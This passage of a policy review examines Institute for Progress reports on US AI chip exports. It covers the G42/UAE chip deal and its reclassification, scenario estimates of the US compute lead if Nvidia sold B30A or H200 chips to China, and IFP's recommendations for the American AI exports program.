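The deal moved slowly at first. On 25 October 2025, before G42 had received its first approval under the deal, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had collected information in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given Huawei flight software technology, which the Chinese military then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. FDD called G42's role unconfirmed and suggested that the administration consider suspending further transfers.

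If the story is true, the fears about G42 were well founded, and interviews with the company were a poor basis for trust, as nothing about such a transfer appears in the January report. The story doesn't show that G42's break with China was false, because the intelligence dates from the year before G42 says it sold its Chinese investments.

The administration went ahead less than a month later. On 19 November it authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. This was about a third of G42's expected yearly share. In 2026 Adamson told Broadband Breakfast that the deal was progressing slowly and that only a fraction of the promised chips had been approved. (The outlet also has her placing the UAE in group D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. It was in D:3 and D:4.)

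She also mentioned Iranian attacks on data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. The January 2025 report had not considered this danger, and had treated fast construction as one of the UAE's great advantages. By July 2026, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data center there less profitable than one in the United States.

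That month BIS gave the UAE the better classification that Emirati officials had asked for in 2024, moving the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, alongside traditional American allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a license. Other companies in the UAE still need one unless BIS approves them. These include state-owned companies such as e&, so Washington keeps some control over the firms that Allen and colleagues had wanted it to ask about.

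For G42, though, the rule differs greatly from what Adamson had recommended. She wanted the UAE to earn a better classification by meeting specific security requirements. BIS justifies the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its progress on export controls, but Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China. It also notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company started by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. This makes Adamson's warning about favors look reasonable, although it does not prove that the purchase influenced policy.

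BIS had written its limits on remote access by China into the licenses, so those limits ended when the licenses did. BIS closed part of this gap four months later. Since 19 November 2026, exporters anywhere have needed a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The July rule still requires approved companies to obey controls of this type, so the new one should apply to G42. The new control may not stop a Chinese customer that hides behind a shell company, which was one of Egan's worries in 2025.

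G42's own license-free access is temporary. G42 and Core42 are supposed to become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they don't, they will have to apply to BIS to keep that access.

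## 2025 and 2026: chip sales to China and AI exports

Adamson wrote two reports at IFP in late 2025, with Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist, on whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China. The three 2026 reports that IFP lists under her name cover the effect of Chinese orders on American chip supply, the US program to promote AI exports, and the American lead over China.

### The B30A

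*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) assesses the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly designing for the Chinese market. Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The US government had approved only limited sales of a much weaker chip, the H20, but in August 2025 President Trump said he might accept a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Nvidia had not released the B30A, so the four authors used specifications reported in the press.

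They compare chips by processing performance, memory bandwidth and price. Processing performance is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, and it mostly determines how fast the chip can train a model. US export rules express it as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of calculations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory, and it usually limits how fast the chip can run a trained model. Price matters because a buyer can link many weaker chips into one cluster, which makes performance per dollar more important than the performance of a single chip.

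These are the approximate figures in IFP's reports:

| Chip | Processing (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (best Blackwell) | 60,000 | 8 | $53,000 |
| B30A (expected) | 30,000 | 4 | $22,500 |
| H200 (previous generation) | 15,800 | 4.8 | $30,000–34,000 |
| H20 (made for China) | 2,400 | 4 | $10,000–13,000 |

The B30A was essentially half a B300 at slightly less than half the price. It had more than 12 times the H20's processing performance, and more than 18 times the US export control threshold for chips of its type. But its memory bandwidth was the same as the H20's, so the report's phrase "12 times as powerful" is misleading for running models, though fair for training them. Compared with Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip, the B30A had more than double the processing performance, 25 percent more bandwidth and 2.9 times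 the processing performance per dollar.

To match a B300 cluster, a Chinese lab would need twice as many B30As. Adamson and colleagues estimate that the servers would cost 1.1 times as much, the networking twice as much and the energy 0.8 times as much. Servers make up 71 percent of a typical cluster's cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so the whole cluster would cost 1.24 times as much. They round the increase to "around 20%" and think Chinese subsidies could easily cover it. They partly guessed the server price, extrapolating from servers that use the H20 and H200.

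### From chip sales to the American lead

The report's main result is a set of nine scenarios for 2026. Each one estimates how many chips China would get, converts them into B300-equivalents and compares the total with American purchases. In the fourth scenario, Nvidia sells B30As to China and manufacturers can expand output to meet the extra demand:

1. American chip companies plan to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, of which Nvidia accounts for 63 percent, or 4.34 million.
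2. China buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls of 2022. That is about 1.13 million B300-equivalents, or 2.26 million B30As.
3. Chinese companies make another 167,000 B300-equivalents themselves, which brings China's total to 1.30 million.
4. American customers get 75 percent of the planned 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, and partner countries get the rest.
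5. Dividing 5.17 million by 1.30 million gives the United States 4.0 times as much new computing power as China.

If manufacturers cannot expand, China's chips come out of other customers' share and the lead falls to 3.3. In a more pessimistic pair of scenarios, China buys 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output and the lead is 2.4 or 1.7. If every American chip company sold on that scale, the lead would be 1.6, or China would be ahead by a factor of 1.1. (The report gives sales in the 1.6 scenario as 31 percent of planned output, but the result only works with 45 percent. The 31 percent is China's share of the enlarged total.)

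With no exports and no smuggling, the lead would be 31. This figure makes the B30A look most dangerous, but it is much less reliable than the 4.0. Doubling the estimate of China's own production would cut the 31 to about 15, but the 4.0 only to 3.5. The 31 also depends on perfect enforcement. If smugglers got 4 percent of American output to China, the lead under a ban would be about 12, which is a more realistic starting point.

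Even 4 percent may be too high. It comes to roughly a million H100-equivalents in one year, while *Chip smuggling*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts almost 300,000 in all public allegations up to the end of 2025. But Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected.

The ratios also cover only chips made in 2026. Adamson and colleagues estimate that the United States already leads China in AI supercomputing by about five to one, so even a 31-to-1 ratio in that year's chips would not have given it 31 times China's total AI computing power. The scenarios with legal sales also assume that the Chinese government would let its companies buy freely, although it had just told them to stop buying the H20.

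### The H200 and H100

The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to export the B30A. It then considered exporting the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), published on 7 December with Adamson as fourth author, applied the same method to the H200. Its estimates of the American lead also hold for the H100, which has the same processing performance but less memory.

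This comparison was harder because the two generations use different number formats. Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hoppers need at least 8 bits. A B300 does three times as many calculations per second with 4 bits as with 8, but AI companies were not yet known to get this speedup in training, so Khan and colleagues give results for both formats. With 8 bits, an H200 cluster delivers about 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as a B300 cluster, so matching American labs would cost around 50 percent more. With 4 bits, it delivers about 20 percent as much.

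They assume that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on B30As, get 70 percent as much computing power for the same money, and keep smuggling some Blackwells. Measured by 8-bit performance, unlimited sales would cut the American lead in computing power from new chips from 21-fold to between 4.0-fold and 1.3-fold. If American companies made full use of 4-bit calculation, the lead would fall from 49-fold to between 6.7-fold and 2.1-fold. Selling the H200 was therefore less harmful than selling the B30A, but how much less depended on whether companies could make full use of 4-bit calculation, which nobody had yet done at scale.

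Nvidia's marketing suggested a much bigger gap, advertising Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. Khan and colleagues divide this by 2 for the number format, 3.5 for networking and 2.5 for price, which leaves a 1.7-fold advantage. The networking step is the weakest, because it assumes China could link H200s in larger groups than the eight Nvidia now supports. Industry experts told IFP that without such links, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective for a typical large model.

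### What the government allowed

The administration approved H200 sales soon after the report came out. A January 2026 BIS rule lets exporters apply for licenses case by case. China can receive at most half as many of each chip as American users have bought, according to CNAS (2026), and only the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X look likely to qualify. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) reports that the US government also takes a 25 percent cut and that Chinese buyers must attest that they will not use the chips for military purposes.

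IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), published on 27 March, estimates that the cap allows between 817,000 and one million chips, nearly all of them H200s. This is less than half of what Chinese companies had ordered by January, so the scenarios with unlimited sales now look too pessimistic. The cap still allows about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that quantity mattered most, and that a few hundred thousand chips would be very different from several million.

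An export license does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia paused H200 production in early March because the Chinese government had not yet approved imports. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China had approved them and production would restart. IFP's March report gives no figure for deliveries. Chips were still a central topic when Trump and Huang went to Beijing in May, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

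### Do chips for China leave fewer for Americans?

The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS did not say how it would check this, so the March report proposes a method that treats chips already in stock separately from new production.

IFP found only weak evidence of harm from selling existing stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers reportedly paid about $27,000 per chip, less than the online price in the United States. Some Americans might have bought at that price, though large customers may already have been paying less. IFP recommends that BIS ask exporters for private order and price data, and provides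 a list of questions.

The evidence on new production is much stronger. The H200 shares factory capacity, packaging and high-bandwidth memory with newer chips. Suppliers of all three were sold out or nearly sold out, and American companies wanted more chips than they could get. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly moved that capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, for American customers.

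IFP estimates how much computing power the United States loses by comparing the memory each chip uses. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a Blackwell B200 uses eight, so each H200 takes the memory for three-quarters of a B200. That fraction of a B200 does 3,375 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200, so the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that suppliers cannot make extra memory and that the B200s would otherwise have gone to Americans. The estimate is a good argument against making new H200s for China but a poor one against selling old stock, which needs no new memory.

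### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would meet Chinese demand that would otherwise go to Huawei. Huawei would then earn less and improve more slowly, they argue, and Chinese developers would keep writing software for American chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) describes the ban as "achieving exactly what China wanted". It adds that the H200 uses a 2022 design, so China would get good American chips but not the best. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) defends the decision by arguing that denying China individual chips no longer matters much strategically.

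Selling China a million H200s at $27,000 each would also bring in $27 billion, with a share for the US government. This revenue argument is strongest for unsold stock, because while production is sold out, a new chip for China mostly replaces a sale to someone else.

Adamson and her co-authors gave two main answers to the argument about Huawei. The first was that Huawei is limited by how much its factories can produce, not by a lack of customers. They expected it to make 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026, because export controls keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, separately puts Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia alone, which is roughly the top of IFP's range when that is also measured against Nvidia alone. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, American chips add to China's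 supply without replacing any of Huawei's.

Their second answer is that the Chinese government will reserve some demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. Its order to stop buying the H20 supports this. They expected such bans to be short-lived because China needed the chips, and the H200 approval in March fits that prediction.

The dependence argument is harder to dismiss. Under a complete ban, the Chinese government might send Huawei's chips to China's best AI developers, who would improve Huawei's unreliable software. Khan and colleagues concede this is plausible, but reply that it is already happening, since the government has made the AI company DeepSeek work with Huawei. They add that better software will not help much if Huawei cannot make enough chips.

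Both replies depend on China's factories staying far behind. To keep them there, Adamson and colleagues recommended banning all exports to China of immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips, and guarding more carefully against the diversion of high-bandwidth memory. An analyst they cited thought China was unlikely to make much progress with its own lithography machines within ten years, but that now looks too confident. According to CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?*, a Chinese state-backed company has begun producing such machines, and one new estimate is that Huawei will meet half of China's demand by 2028. Their reply was strong for 2026 but may soon weaken.

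### Promoting AI exports elsewhere

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI abroad, including chips, models, applications and security. Chosen packages would get federal financing, faster export licenses and diplomatic help. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, published on 2 March 2026, began as a response to the department's request for comments and makes nine recommendations.

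Four of the recommendations concern the export packages. IFP wants American-run cloud services to count as exports, because they are quick to set up and the operator can check customers and cut off access. It wants packages to come in different sizes, so that a country with little demand doesn't get a data center it cannot fill. Its example is the Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya, where construction had reportedly not started by September 2025. For governments that worry about foreign control, IFP suggests local data centers and hardware that protects data during processing. It also wants the center now called CAISSI to help design a toolkit that other countries could use to test American models themselves.

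Another four recommendations are about running the program:

- Diplomats should talk about practical problems such as health care and farming, because talk of American "dominance" puts customers off.
- Packages with large amounts of computing power should include basic security, such as customer checks and measures against smuggling.
- The government should judge projects by whether data centers open, fill up and keep their customers, since the sums announced at signing ceremonies prove little.
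- American companies should be able to apply alone, without forming a consortium.

The last is to spend scarce money in countries where American and Chinese companies are still competing, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. IFP picked nine countries with large economies and populations, strong Chinese influence in technology, and no firm alignment with either side. Europe and the Gulf would be lower priorities because American companies are already strong or expanding there.

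This advice is mostly practical, but better messaging will not resolve a conflict within it. IFP recommends cloud services partly because they create "long-term dependence on American infrastructure", which many of these governments want to avoid. Local data centers meet the legal part of that concern, but the customer still relies on an American operator who can revoke access.

The administration does not seem to have followed the advice on countries. Its later call for proposals named no target markets and gave vague selection criteria, according to Just Security. In August 2026, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, from the Berlin think tank GPPi, found that officials still seemed divided over how to work with other countries and how to reconcile promoting exports with controlling them.

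### Doubling the American lead

IFP published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* on 19 October 2026. According to its subtitle, "existing federal authorities" could double the current lead by the end of 2027, which suggests the steps would not need a new law. The paper is an IFP proposal, not government policy. IFP does not date Adamson's contribution, so it is unclear whether she worked on it before or after joining CAISSI.

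The title and subtitle do not specify how to measure the lead, and the choice matters a lot. The 2025 reports compared computing power, but many people measure the lead in time. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts American models six to nine months ahead and American computing capacity at about seven times China's. Doubling Wang's figures would mean a lead of 12 to 18 months, or about 14 times the capacity. The government has more direct influence over capacity, because it can restrict chips and chipmaking equipment but has little control over how quickly Chinese researchers improve their models.
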